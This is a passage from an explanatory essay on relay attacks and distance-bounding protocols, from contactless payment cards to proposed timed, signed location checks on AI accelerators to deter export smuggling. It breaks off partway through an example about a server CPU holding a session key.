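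Visa had also proposed a defence against relays in general. Each card would choose a random identifier when it first made contact with the reader and repeat it later in signed data, so the reader could compare the two. Visa assumed that an attacker's phone could not copy the identifier. Radu and colleagues copied it with an old Android phone whose software restrictions they had removed. The reader contributed nothing random to this step and did not time it, so the researchers could take as long as they needed. Visa replied that it had meant the defence to stop people with unmodified phones.

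Mastercard's protocol does use a timer, and it resisted relay attacks better. The researchers could not find a bank-issued card that supported it, so they bought a test card. They held it at five angles and six heights, from 5 to 31 millimetres above the reader, to approximate how customers hold cards. The first reply took 53 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 13, and moving the card a couple of centimetres changed the time noticeably.

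A relay only has to be faster than the slowest reply the reader must accept. The slowest honest reply took 79.6 milliseconds. With the card held in a good position, three of ten relayed replies took between 67.8 and 77.1 milliseconds, so they looked normal. Mastercard welcomed the work and said newer cards would be quicker and much harder to relay. That may well be right, since the result comes from a single test card.

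The same card's timing was far steadier when it answered the simple messages that set up the radio connection. Those replies took 1.12 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 1 microsecond, wherever the researchers held the card. They therefore proposed a protocol called L1RP, which moves Mastercard's exchange of random numbers to this early stage and has the card sign both numbers later. In 30 trials of a prototype, the standard deviation was 2.3 microseconds. The researchers concede that a relay like the one Francillon and colleagues used on cars might still get through, though nobody had yet shown one on the frequency payment cards use. According to their undated page, *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, Mastercard and the card industry's standards body have accepted L1RP, and it is on its way into the international standard for contactless cards.

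### Relays as a business

In 2007, the British payments association knew of no relay attacks on Chip and PIN. Drimer and Murdoch thought this was because criminals had easier ways to steal. Since then, phones have gained NFC, the short-range radio that contactless cards use, and an app can now replace the doctored terminal and the fake card.

*Analysis of NGate malware campaign (NFC relay)* (Ratajczak, 2025) describes a campaign against customers of Polish banks. A message about a supposed technical problem or security incident tricks the victim into installing malware on an Android phone. The malware relays signals from the victim's payment card to a device that a criminal is holding at a cash machine, while the card stays with the victim. This is almost exactly the mafia fraud that Desmedt and his co-authors described, with the victim's phone in place of the restaurant.

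Criminals no longer have to write the software themselves. Group-IB's *TX-NFC* describes a Chinese-language operation that supplies relay apps to other fraudsters, who use them to pay in shops while the victim's card is in another country. Cleafy's *NFC relay goes local* reports that some newer malware also captures the PIN, which lets thieves exceed the contactless payment limit. Cleafy sees signs that the developers used AI to help write this malware.

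The number of attacks is growing fast. Security MEA's *NFC Relay Attacks on Smartphones Surged by 188% in 2026* reports that the security company Kaspersky blocked 35,600 NFC attacks on Android phones in the first four months of 2026, up from about 12,300 in the same months of 2025. These figures count only attacks that Kaspersky's software stopped, so they are a poor measure of how much money criminals stole, but they do show that relays have become a common crime.

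### Milliseconds as distance

Phone relays are slow because, as Kuhn and colleagues note, wifi, Bluetooth and mobile networks each add at least a few milliseconds of delay, often more than ten. Most of the malware now in circulation would fail if cards always answered within a millisecond or two and readers rejected slower replies.

Such a limit would not show that the card was nearby, because a radio signal travels 300 km in one millisecond, enough to reach a card 150 km away and return. Someone with faster relay equipment could use a card in another city. The table converts the timings researchers measured on cards and cars into distances, assuming in the attacker's favour that the relay equipment adds no delay.

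| What the verifier times | Variation or tolerated delay | Distance, there and back |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, Mastercard test card | 13 ms (standard deviation) | 2,000 km |
| Car key, most lenient car | 10–20 ms | 1,500–3,000 km |
| Random numbers, MIFARE card | 0.1–0.2 ms | 15–30 km |
| Car key, strictest car | 35 µs | 5 km |
| Random numbers, L1RP prototype | 2.3 µs (standard deviation) | 350 m |
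| Single bits, Drimer and Murdoch's prototype | tens of nanoseconds | 6 m |

Francillon and colleagues give about twice these distances for cars, because they count the signal's travel in one direction only.

Only the single-bit exchange comes close to the timing precision a shop or a car needs, and it is also the only one that requires new hardware on both sides. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur that only has to rule out China could tolerate a millisecond of variation in a chip's reply times, but not the 13 milliseconds of Mastercard's test card, because a signal can travel to Hainan and back in 12 milliseconds.

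## Up to 2018: protocols meant to stop a prover from helping an accomplice

A stricter time limit does not stop terrorist fraud, because the accomplice is next to the verifier and already has the answers. Removing the limit would make the fraud easier, because the accomplice could then relay every message to the distant prover and back. Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini (2013) conclude in *Secure Distance Bounding Verification using Physical-Channel Properties* that no protocol without time measurement can resist terrorist fraud unless something limits how much the prover and accomplice can communicate.

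In 2004, Bussard and Bagga proposed, as a deterrent, designing the answers so that anyone who has all of them can work out the key.

### Two registers that give away the key

Nobody can work back from Hancke and Kuhn's two registers to the key, so a dishonest prover can safely share them. Suppose instead that the prover computes a fresh register A for each run and sets register B to A ⊕ key. As before, it answers from the first register if the challenge is 0 and from the second if it is 1. With the four-bit key 1011, a run might look like this:

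| Round | Key bit | Register A | Register B | Challenge | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An eavesdropper sees only one bit from each pair. He learns nothing about the key bit from the reply of 0 in round 1, because that reply is equally likely whether the key bit is 0 or 1. The prover uses a new register A in the next run, so the eavesdropper can't learn the other bit of each pair by listening again.

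An accomplice must be ready for either challenge in each round, so he needs both registers. But XORing the two registers gives him the key (0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011), and he can then compute the registers himself and pass as the prover at any time. If the prover gives him only register A, he is sure to answer correctly in round 2, where the two registers agree. He has a 1/2 chance in each of the other three rounds, so he passes with probability 1/8.

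In Bussard and Bagga's own version, register B is the key minus register A. The prover commits to every bit of both registers before the timed rounds and afterwards opens the commitments to the bits it used. It then proves that the committed registers add up to the secret behind its public key, without revealing that secret. This takes a lot of computation. Reid and colleagues designed a protocol in 2007 that needs less, but it gave a mafia-fraud attacker a (3/4)ⁿ chance of success, compared with (1/2)ⁿ for Bussard and Bagga's. The Swiss-Knife protocol of 2008 added a final phase to Reid and colleagues' design to fix this.

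These protocols assume that the prover, like Alice with her rented passport, has reason to fear what an accomplice might do with the key. This assumption is a poor fit for the owners of AI chips, because a company that owns both the distant device and the one near the verifier has nobody to distrust.

### Attacks and repairs

*The Bussard-Bagga and Other Distance-Bounding Protocols under Attacks* showed that Bussard and Bagga's protocol protects against neither distance fraud nor terrorist fraud. Avoine and colleagues explain both attacks in their survey.

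The distance fraud works because the prover chooses register A. If its key is 26, it can choose 13, which makes register B 26 − 13 = 13. The two registers then contain the same bits, so the answer doesn't depend on the challenge and a distant prover can send it early. With an odd key the registers can't be identical, but the prover can make them differ in only one round and pass at least half the time.

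In the terrorist fraud, the prover sends the accomplice one number, the value that all the commitments must give when combined. The accomplice commits to random bits of his own and adjusts one commitment so that the combination gives this value. He can't open that commitment, but the verifier asks for only one of the two answers in each round, so half the time it never asks for the answer tied to that commitment. The distant prover then supplies the final proof, which by design reveals nothing about the key.

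The distance fraud alone would have refuted the protocol's main claim. Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade point out in *Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats* that a prover able to cheat alone without revealing its key can also cheat with an accomplice, who only has to pass messages along.

Tying the answers to the key can also endanger honest provers. Suppose an attacker sits between an honest card and a nearby reader, and changes one challenge from 0 to 1 and nothing else. The card then answers from register B when the reader expects the bit from register A. If the reader accepts, the two bits are equal and the key bit is 0. If it rejects, the key bit is 1. The attacker can learn the whole key by repeating this once for each bit.

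For this attack, the attacker only needs to see whether the reader accepted, which is usually obvious when the reader controls a door. The paper on Bussard and Bagga's protocol describes attacks that use this information against several later variants, including the one by Reid and colleagues. In the Swiss-Knife protocol, the prover uses its key to confirm which challenges it received, so the reader detects a changed challenge whatever the key bit is. This confirmation serves the same purpose as the final signature in Brands and Chaum's protocol.

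Brelurut and colleagues surveyed 42 protocols and found new terrorist-fraud attacks on eleven. In most of these attacks, the prover could precompute its answers and send them all to the accomplice, who still couldn't recover the key. The researchers also improved distance-fraud attacks on ten protocols that rely on a pseudorandom function. Such a function can look random to outsiders and still produce two identical registers for one special input. A prover that knows this input can use it as its nonce and answer challenges before they arrive. The attack works only if the function has such a trapdoor, so it is more a flaw in the security proofs than a practical threat to a system with a well-chosen function.

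### Partial help and rival definitions

A prover might try to help an accomplice without revealing everything, by sending both possible response bits for most rounds and only one for the rest. In each round with a missing bit, the accomplice would have a 3/4 chance of answering correctly, the same chance a mafia-fraud attacker has in each round of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol.

In a protocol with 128 rounds, one for each bit of the key, a prover who holds back a bit in 20 rounds gives the accomplice about a 1 in 315 chance of passing. The accomplice also learns 108 bits of the key, which leaves about a million possibilities for the rest. An ordinary computer could try them all in seconds, given a recording of an earlier run to test them against, so the prover has effectively given away the key.

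Tolerance for errors makes partial help more attractive. With 64 rounds and four wrong answers allowed, as in the example in the last section, the prover could hold back one bit in each of 16 rounds and the accomplice would still pass 63% of the time. The accomplice would then be missing 16 bits of a 64-bit key and could easily search the 65,536 possibilities. A designer who checks only whether the accomplice received the complete key would wrongly conclude that the prover had kept its secret.

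A more useful question is whether the accomplice can still pass once the prover stops helping, which Mitrokotsa, Onete and Vaudenay ask in *Mafia Fraud Attack against the RČ Distance-Bounding Protocol*. If he can, the prover has suffered the consequence that the protocol was meant to impose.

Researchers disagreed about how to define this formally. Under Dürholz and colleagues' first formal definition, the prover and accomplice could not communicate during the timed rounds, which Avoine and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also think the definition may be so strict that hardly any protocol could satisfy it.

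Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay proposed a broader notion called collusion fraud, which Brelurut and colleagues define using two probabilities, γ and γ′. A protocol resists collusion fraud if any help that lets an accomplice pass with probability at least γ also teaches him enough to succeed in a later attack, without further help, with probability at least γ′. For example, if γ is 1/2, γ′ is 1/10 and a prover can help an accomplice pass half the time, the protocol is resistant if the accomplice can later pass one time in five without help, but not if he can never do better than one in 100. The later attack may involve other honest devices and verifiers, so the accomplice doesn't have to repeat the original set-up.

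A later definition by Vaudenay requires that anyone who knows everything the participants near the verifier saw over several successful runs could reconstruct the key. According to Avoine and colleagues, some of these definitions imply others, some are incomparable, and there is little consensus on which to use.

A protocol can satisfy any of these definitions even if the verifier accepts a prover on another continent. The definitions measure what the accomplice gains from the fraud, and that gain deters a prover only if the prover doesn't want the accomplice to have it.

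### Hijacking an honest prover's distance

In 2012, Cremers and colleagues described a fraud that needs no accomplice at all. In distance hijacking, a distant prover passes by exploiting honest provers that really are near. Their example is a secure building with a mainframe that staff can log into wirelessly, but only from inside. A thief with a stolen smartcard is sitting in a van in the car park with a powerful antenna. The mainframe uses Brands and Chaum's protocol, here with only four rounds:

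1. An employee inside the building logs in. Her card picks the bits 0, 1, 1, 0 and sends a commitment to them. The thief only listens.
2. The mainframe sends the challenges 1, 1, 0, 0, one at a time, and her card immediately replies 1, 0, 1, 0. The timing correctly shows that the replies came from inside.
3. Her card opens the commitment and signs the list of challenges and replies, 11 10 01 00. The thief jams this message so that the mainframe doesn't receive it, but picks it up himself.
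4. The stolen card signs the same list with its own key. The thief sends this signature to the mainframe, along with the employee's opening of the commitment.
5. The mainframe finds that the commitment matches the replies, the replies were quick and the signature is valid. It concludes that the stolen card is inside the building and lets the thief log in.

Making the answers reveal the key would not deter this thief. The key isn't his, so he has little reason to protect it, and any key bits he sent would go to the employee's card, which would delete them.

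Cremers and colleagues found distance hijacking attacks on 10 of the 19 protocols they analysed, including all those that closely followed Brands and Chaum's structure. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and its descendants resisted these attacks because the timed replies themselves depend on the prover's key. The employee's card would answer from registers computed with her key, so its answers would be wrong for the stolen card.

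Several obvious repairs fail. Adding the prover's name to the final signature doesn't help, because the thief signs with the stolen card's name. Mixing an identity number into each reply with exclusive-or helps little. If the employee's number and the stolen card's number differ in only three bits, the thief has to guess and overwrite only three replies, and he has a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding. Encrypting the untimed messages doesn't help if the thief can pose as a verifier to the employee's card, because the card will then send him the commitment and opening over a secure connection, and he can pass them on.

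Binding the identity to the timed exchange so that nobody can alter the link does work. The prover can commit to its name together with its random bits, so that no one else can claim those bits before the exchange is over. Or it can calculate its replies from a hash of its name and a random number. Either way, the thief can no longer present the employee's replies as the stolen card's. Cremers and colleagues say the changes need no extra messages or cryptographic operations.

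Even a repaired protocol can be vulnerable if nearby devices run a different one on the same hardware. Cremers and colleagues imagine an honest device using a variant of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol in which the verifier supplies the contents of the registers, perhaps because the device can't generate good random numbers. A distant attacker could pose as the device's verifier and fill its registers with the contents of his own. The device would then answer the real verifier's challenges for him.

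The proposed defence is to place decoy provers near the verifier and use a protocol in which sharing the answers reveals the key. An attacker who loads his registers into a decoy gives his key to the verifier. This use of key leakage works whether or not the attacker trusts an accomplice, but only if he picks a decoy.

### From a distance to a position

A single verifier can only show that a prover is somewhere within a circle around it. *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (Čapkun and Hubaux, 2006) describes verifiable multilateration, which uses at least three verifiers to find a prover's position inside the triangle they form. This works because a prover can delay its replies to appear farther away, but can't appear nearer.

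For example, three verifiers could form a triangle, with the first two 10 km apart and the third 8 km north of the midpoint between them. A device 3 km north of that midpoint would be 5.8 km from each of the first two verifiers and 5 km from the third. The goal might be to make it appear 1 km farther west and 1 km farther south.

| Verifier | True distance | Distance it must show | Change needed |
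|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 5.8 km | 4.5 km | 1.4 km shorter |
| Southeast | 5.8 km | 6.3 km | 0.5 km longer |
| North | 5.0 km | 6.1 km | 1.1 km longer |

The device can delay its replies to the southeast and north verifiers, but it would have to reply to the southwest one before receiving the challenge. Any move from one point in the triangle to another brings the device closer to at least one corner, so faking the move always requires replying to a challenge before it arrives. Outside the triangle, the device could fake a move away from all three corners at once just by delaying its replies.

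The authority that collects the measurements therefore applies two tests. It calculates the position that best fits the measured distances and checks that each distance matches that position to within the expected error. It then checks that the position lies inside a triangle of verifiers. If either test fails, it rejects the position. In three dimensions, the method needs four verifiers, which form a pyramid instead of a triangle.

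Čapkun and Hubaux were thinking of short-range radio, for which they cite an error of 15 cm at a distance of 2 km. On the internet, indirect routes and queues would make the agreement test reject honest devices unless the permitted error was very large. Location checks that use internet landmarks would therefore have to rely on overlapping circles alone.

Cremers and colleagues show that a hijacker can also exploit the use of several verifiers. He can use one honest device's distance to the first verifier, another's to the second and a third's to the third. The verifiers then locate him where the three circles drawn from those distances meet, even if nothing is there. Cremers and colleagues also found that a location protocol with a proof of "maximal security" was vulnerable to hijacking, because it was built on Brands and Chaum's protocol and its proof did not cover who was at the claimed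 place.

### Attackers on every side

Verifiable multilateration assumes that one device answers all the verifiers. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that if the device's position is its only credential, a group of attackers can imitate it whatever protocol the verifiers use.

The attack is easiest to follow on a straight line. Two verifiers are 1,200 km apart, and a device claims to be halfway between them. Nothing is there, but one attacker is 150 km to the left of that point and another is 150 km to the right. All signals travel at 300,000 km per second, and computing takes no time.

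| Time | Honest device at the midpoint | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Both verifiers send challenges | Both verifiers send challenges |
| 1.5 ms | | Each attacker intercepts the nearer verifier's challenge and forwards it to the other |
| 2 ms | Receives both challenges and replies | |
| 2.5 ms | | Each attacker now has both challenges and replies to the nearer verifier |
| 4 ms | Replies reach both verifiers | Replies reach both verifiers |

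Each attacker works out the answer half a millisecond late, but its reply takes half a millisecond less to reach the verifier waiting for it. The verifiers therefore receive the same messages at the same times as they would from an honest device.

The general proof places an attacker on the line between each verifier and the claimed position, with all the attackers at the same distance from that position. They forward every message they intercept to each other, with delays chosen so that all of them receive it at the same moment. Each attacker then runs its own copy of the honest device's program, slightly later than the honest device would. Adding verifiers or rounds doesn't help, because the attackers never need to outnumber the verifiers. Assuming that the attackers can't break encryption doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't require it.

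Chandran and colleagues got around the result by assuming a limit on how much the attackers can store and having the verifiers broadcast more random data than anyone can record. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues observe in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* that the proofs also need another strong restriction on the attackers.

An attacker can't both keep a quantum challenge and forward it, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. But *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) proved that attackers who share enough entangled particles beforehand can defeat every quantum protocol too. If they share none, they can pass each round of the simplest scheme at most about 89% of the time, and the verifiers can repeat it until the attackers are almost certain to fail.

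### What a secret key changes

The attackers on the line succeed because they know everything the honest device would know. If the reply has to include a signature that only the device can make, neither attacker can produce it at 2.5 milliseconds. They have to get it from the device, which takes extra time if the device is somewhere else. Chandran and colleagues say that verifiers can avoid the problem of cloned provers by giving every prover tamper-proof, unclonable hardware that contains a secret. They set this case aside because they wanted position to be the only credential.

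In *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data*, Kent (2010) describes a scheme for a tag that shares a string of secret bits with the verifiers. One verifier on each side sends the tag a random bit, timed so that both arrive together. The two bits determine which of four secret bits the tag sends back. If the four are 1, 0, 0, 1, numbered from 0 to 3, then a 1 from the left and a 0 from the right select number 2, which is a 0. The tag sends that bit to both verifiers and never releases the other three.

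An attacker without the tag has to guess a secret bit at each query and is wrong half the time, so his chance of passing 20 queries is about 1 in a million. Kent also considers an adversary who can move the tag but can't read or alter its contents, much like someone with a diverted AI chip. A tag in the wrong place receives at least one of the verifiers' bits too late, or its answer takes too long to get back. The adversary could feed it a guessed bit early, but a wrong guess may make it release the wrong secret bit. The tag needs quantum communication only to renew its supply of secret bits. Without quantum communication, the scheme works until the supply runs out.

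Kent therefore drops one assumption of the impossibility result, that the attackers know everything the device knows. The device must hold a secret, and the verifiers must arrange a way to recognise it before the device leaves their hands. Nobody else may be able to read or copy the secret, and the timed reply must depend on it. The attackers can still stand anywhere, intercept every message, coordinate secretly and compute instantly.

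The key is evidence only of its own location. If the attackers extract it and put a copy on each side of the claimed place, both copies can sign, and the two-attacker timetable works again.

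## 2024: the timed check proposed for AI chips and the attacks a chip-bound key prevents

AI accelerators come close to meeting Kent's conditions. Each one leaves the factory with its own secret key, and the maker can record the matching public key before selling the chip. In April 2024, Brass and Aarne proposed using these keys and a network of landmarks to check that exported chips had not gone to restricted countries.

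They concentrate on the timing. They only outline how a chip should prove its identity, and leave for later work where to store the key, which protocol the chip should follow and whether the landmark should also identify itself. They discuss slow replies, private fibre and captured landmarks at length, but do not go through the frauds that researchers had studied in contactless cards. Most of those frauds fail against a reply that is both signed and timed, though for different reasons.

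### Ruling out a country

A chip can pass the check if its greatest possible distance from a landmark is less than the landmark's distance from the nearest restricted territory. Brass and Aarne illustrate this with real network measurements. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Messages take 4.665 milliseconds each way, so at the speed of light in fibre the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, messages take 24.24 milliseconds each way. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of the landmark, so the regulator should investigate.

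The 933 km circle includes part of North Korea, but Brass and Aarne think it extremely unlikely that a chip there could reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds, because the country's internet connections are so poor. The result also depends on the signal travelling in fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip would be 1,400 km, which would include Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. A landmark in Tokyo would solve both problems.

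When a check tests only whether a chip is outside a restricted country, using a fixed acceptance threshold, delaying the chip's replies only makes it more likely to fail. In a system that tries to place the chip on a map, slow replies can mislead as well as quick ones. Brass and Aarne cite attacks from 2010 in which Gill and colleagues delayed a computer's replies to move its apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

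Brass and Aarne estimate that a few dozen landmarks at most would cover the world. Regions far from China and Russia, such as South America and Australia, would need only several each, while parts of East and Southeast Asia would need about one per major city. They estimate that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is much higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks alone, but this is still small compared with chipmakers' profits.

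How secure the check has to be depends on who is trying to cheat it. Brass and Aarne borrow three classes of adversary from an earlier report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. A "minimally adversarial" owner, such as an American technology company, spends little on cheating and badly wants to avoid discovery, so basic security is enough. A "covertly adversarial" owner, such as an international shell company, will spend a lot but still wants to stay hidden. The alleged smugglers in the Supermicro case, with their replica servers, would belong in this class. An "openly adversarial" owner, such as a rogue state, will spend even more and doesn't care who finds out. Brass and Aarne think only provably secure hardware or software would withstand an openly adversarial owner. They compare an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

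A rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud. A regulator might therefore be able to rent its landmark servers. Nvidia has since developed its own software, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. In December 2025, an Nvidia official said the estimate would be about as accurate as those of other internet services, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia described the software at the time as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and said that its chips had no tracking hardware or kill switches.

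The service, called Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The same article cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be more than enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or China.

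### A chip in Shenzhen

Suppose a company registers an accelerator in Singapore and then moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. If a landmark in Singapore sends it a challenge, the 5,200 km round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds in fibre, or 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum. The landmark accepts only replies that arrive within 10 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore can easily meet that limit, but no chip in mainland China or Hainan can, because even a signal in a vacuum could travel at most 1,500 km and back in that time, and Hainan, the closer of the two, is nearly 2,000 km away.

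We assume for now that the chip signs instantly and nobody can read its key. In practice, chips take time to sign and networks have jitter, which can hide some of the delay that a relay adds. We also assume that the landmark's clock is right, that nobody can predict the landmark's challenges, and that the registry lists the correct public key for each chip. The owner controls everything else, including a server in the same building as the landmark.

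The server could make up a signature and send it within a fraction of a millisecond, but the landmark would reject it regardless of timing because it would not match the chip's public key. To forge a valid signature, the owner would have to break the signature scheme, which takes about 2¹²⁸ steps for a common key length.

In a replay attack, the owner could have the chip sign many possible challenges before shipping it to Shenzhen, and store the signatures on the server. Whether this works depends on how long the challenges are. Mastercard's relay protection uses 32-bit numbers, which are long enough for a card that a thief can reach for only a few seconds. But a chip that signed a thousand numbers a second would sign all 4.3 billion in 50 days, and at 64 bytes each, the signatures would fit on a laptop.

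The owner wouldn't need to store every signature. In a later plan for implementing the scheme, IAPS suggests that each landmark take about 20 measurements and keep the quickest, so a stored signature for one challenge could be enough. An owner who had spent five days storing a tenth of the signatures would have an 88% chance of holding one for at least one of the 20 challenges. With 256-bit challenges, the owner couldn't store a useful fraction of the possible signatures. The signature therefore prevents replay, provided the challenge it covers is both new and long enough.

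Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that if the landmark did not check which chip was answering, an owner could move the real chip and leave a decoy to answer in its place. With a signature check, the decoy's replies are quick but invalid, even if it is another accelerator of the same model, because it signs with a different key. As long as no two chips share a key, an owner who sends 1,000 chips to Shenzhen and keeps ten in Singapore can pass the check only for those ten.

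In **distance fraud**, the chip has no help from the server in Singapore. To arrive in time, its reply would have to leave Shenzhen at least 7 milliseconds before the challenge got there. But the chip can't sign a number it hasn't received, so a reply sent that early would have the wrong signature. A clock alone would accept that reply, so the landmark also has to check the signature. It can't rely on the signature alone either, because the chip could wait for the challenge and send a correctly signed reply late.

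In a **plain relay**, the server forwards the challenge to Shenzhen and returns the chip's signature. The signature is valid, so only the time limit can stop the attack. It does, because the reply takes at least 17 milliseconds. Using a VPN to make the traffic appear to come from a Singapore address is also a relay. IAPS notes that VPNs and proxies typically add delay, so they make a chip look farther away.

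Besides relaying, an attacker attempting mafia fraud can question the chip early or answer the landmark first, as he could with Brands and Chaum's protocol. If he questions the chip early, he has to guess all 256 bits of the challenge, and his chance of success is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If he answers first, he has to forge a signature. The signature therefore leaves him only relaying, which the timing check prevents.

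He might also try to save time by forwarding the first part of the challenge while the rest is still arriving. But a 100-byte message takes only 0.8 microseconds to arrive on a connection of one gigabit per second, so this would let the chip be at most 120 metres farther away.

**Terrorist fraud.** A dishonest prover needs to give its accomplice something useful other than the key. With Brands and Chaum's protocol, it could hand over the random bits before the timed rounds. A chip that signs the challenge has nothing similar to hand over in advance, because the correct reply depends on a number that the landmark has not yet generated. The accomplice in Singapore has to get each signature from the chip in Shenzhen, which adds a delay that the landmark can measure. The landmark again needs to check both the signature and the response time.

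If the owner could copy the key onto the server in Singapore, the server would return a valid signature in time, and neither check would help. The usual definition of terrorist fraud excludes this case, but it would be the obvious attack for the owner of a diverted chip.

In **distance hijacking**, the owner of the diverted chip in Shenzhen tries to use the quick replies of another company's honest accelerator in Singapore. The thief in the car park could do this because Brands and Chaum's protocol let him sign somebody else's answers afterwards. In the check for AI chips, the quick reply is itself a signature made with the Singapore accelerator's key, so the landmark rejects it. A signature from the chip in Shenzhen would arrive too late to replace it.

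The owner might have a better chance of defeating the check by registering the wrong key. If the registry took public keys from chip owners, the owner could list the Shenzhen chip's serial number with the key of a chip that stays in Singapore. The registry should therefore get the keys directly from the manufacturer.

| Attack | What the landmark receives | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | An invented signature, in time | Signature |
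| Replay | An old signature, in time | Signature, if challenges are new and long |
| Decoy without the key | A signature from the wrong device, in time | Signature |
| Distance fraud | An early reply with a wrong signature, or a valid one that is late | Both |
| Plain relay | A valid signature, late | Clock |
| Mafia fraud | A guess in time, or a valid signature that is late | Both |
| Terrorist fraud, key not shared | Prepared material in time, or a valid signature that is late | Both |
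| Distance hijacking | A neighbour's signature, in time | Signature |
| Copied key | A valid signature, in time | Neither |

### The owner as a mafia-fraud attacker

An attack by the owner of a diverted chip is mafia fraud rather than terrorist fraud, as long as the chip's security processor runs as its maker intended. The owner is dishonest, but the prover is the chip, which signs the challenges it receives and never reveals its key, whoever owns it. The owner can only pass messages to and from the chip, just as the restaurant owner in Desmedt's story could only relay messages to and from the customer's card.

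A location check for AI chips therefore needs to resist mafia fraud, a problem that Brands and Chaum had largely solved by 1993. It needs to solve the much harder problem of terrorist fraud only if the security processor fails, because an intact processor puts the owner in Avoine and colleagues' black-box model.

The comparison understates what the chip's owner can do. The restaurant owner has the card only for the length of a meal, but an accelerator's owner has the chip for years, so 32-bit challenges would be safe enough for the card but not for the chip. The chip's owner also controls its power supply and cooling, and might be able to make it sign faster than the landmark expects. This wouldn't help if signing were instant, but on real hardware any time saved could hide part of the delay a relay adds. The owner can also open the chip's package and try to read the key, and if that succeeded,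 the comparison would no longer hold.

Even with a perfect chip, the owner could attack the landmark. Brass and Aarne warn that the Chinese military could easily reach landmarks inside China. They cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. If the regulator clears a chip whenever a single landmark reports a quick reply, the owner needs to control only one landmark, and could make the one in Singapore report a round trip of 1 millisecond for the chip in Shenzhen.

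Honest landmarks elsewhere would not necessarily expose the lie. Taipei is about 800 km from Shenzhen, so a landmark there might receive a reply too quickly for it to have come from Singapore, but the owner can delay replies to Taipei to match the time expected from Singapore. IAPS recommends a method that still gives accurate results when some landmarks are compromised. For the simpler check, the regulator could require quick replies to at least two landmarks in Singapore, preferably run by different organisations.

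### Why the owner would share the key

Bussard and Bagga's deterrent works only if the prover distrusts its accomplice, but the owner of the chip in Shenzhen may also own the server in Singapore. The deterrent then adds nothing to a location check that already times signatures. The owner cannot share the key while the security processor is intact, and an owner who has read the key risks nothing by giving it to their own server.

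This argument is weaker when the two ends belong to different companies, as they often do in smuggling. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia and then re-exports them to China. A buyer in Shenzhen, for example, might not trust a shell company in Singapore with the key.

But the shell company could do little with the key that would hurt the buyer. It could pass location checks in the chip's name, which is what the buyer wants. It could also use another machine to impersonate the accelerator and deceive customers who rely on attestation to protect their data, but most of the harm would fall on those customers. It could threaten to stop answering the landmark unless the buyer paid more, or give the key to American investigators as evidence, though it could report the buyer without the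 key. Alice risked much more by renting out her passport, since Brigitte could commit crimes in her name.

A regulator could try to discourage buyers from sharing a chip's key by requiring a deposit for each chip and letting anyone who has the key claim the money. A buyer might then be more reluctant to give the key to a shell company. A well-organised company that ran both ends could still use the key at both by keeping it on its own server, although it would have to protect the key from hackers and dishonest employees.

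That leaves only tamper resistance to stop an owner from sharing the key. O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner who could read the key could load it onto another chip and have that chip answer from somewhere else. James Petrie, a chip security specialist, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's key is on the silicon die and difficult to remove. Reading it would take highly specialised tools, though the article adds that this might not deter a motivated attacker. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system, which uses these keys, to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip.

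Brass and Aarne's classes of adversary matter most for key extraction. A rogue state may have a laboratory that can extract a key, but it can't forge a signature any more easily than a shell company can, and neither can send a signal faster than light.

### The computer beside the accelerator

Even a perfectly protected key is not enough if the landmark times the wrong device. IAPS explains that most accelerators can't carry out the location check themselves, so the landmark exchanges messages with the CPU, the general-purpose processor in the same server. The CPU passes the challenge to the accelerator and returns the signature. IAPS says the CPU must only relay messages that the accelerator has signed and must never be able to generate them itself.

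It would be easy to break this rule by accident. Secure internet connections normally use a long-term key only at the start, to establish who is at the other end. The two sides then agree on a temporary session key, which protects everything they send afterwards. In IAPS's plan, the chip sets up a connection of this kind with each landmark, and the landmark then measures the round-trip time with a series of pings. Suppose the session key is in the CPU's memory, the CPU is in Singapore and the accelerator is in Shenzhen:

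1. The CPU opens a connection to the landmark. It sends the opening messages to Shenzhen for the accelerator to sign, which takes at least 17 milliseconds, but the landmark isn't timing this step.
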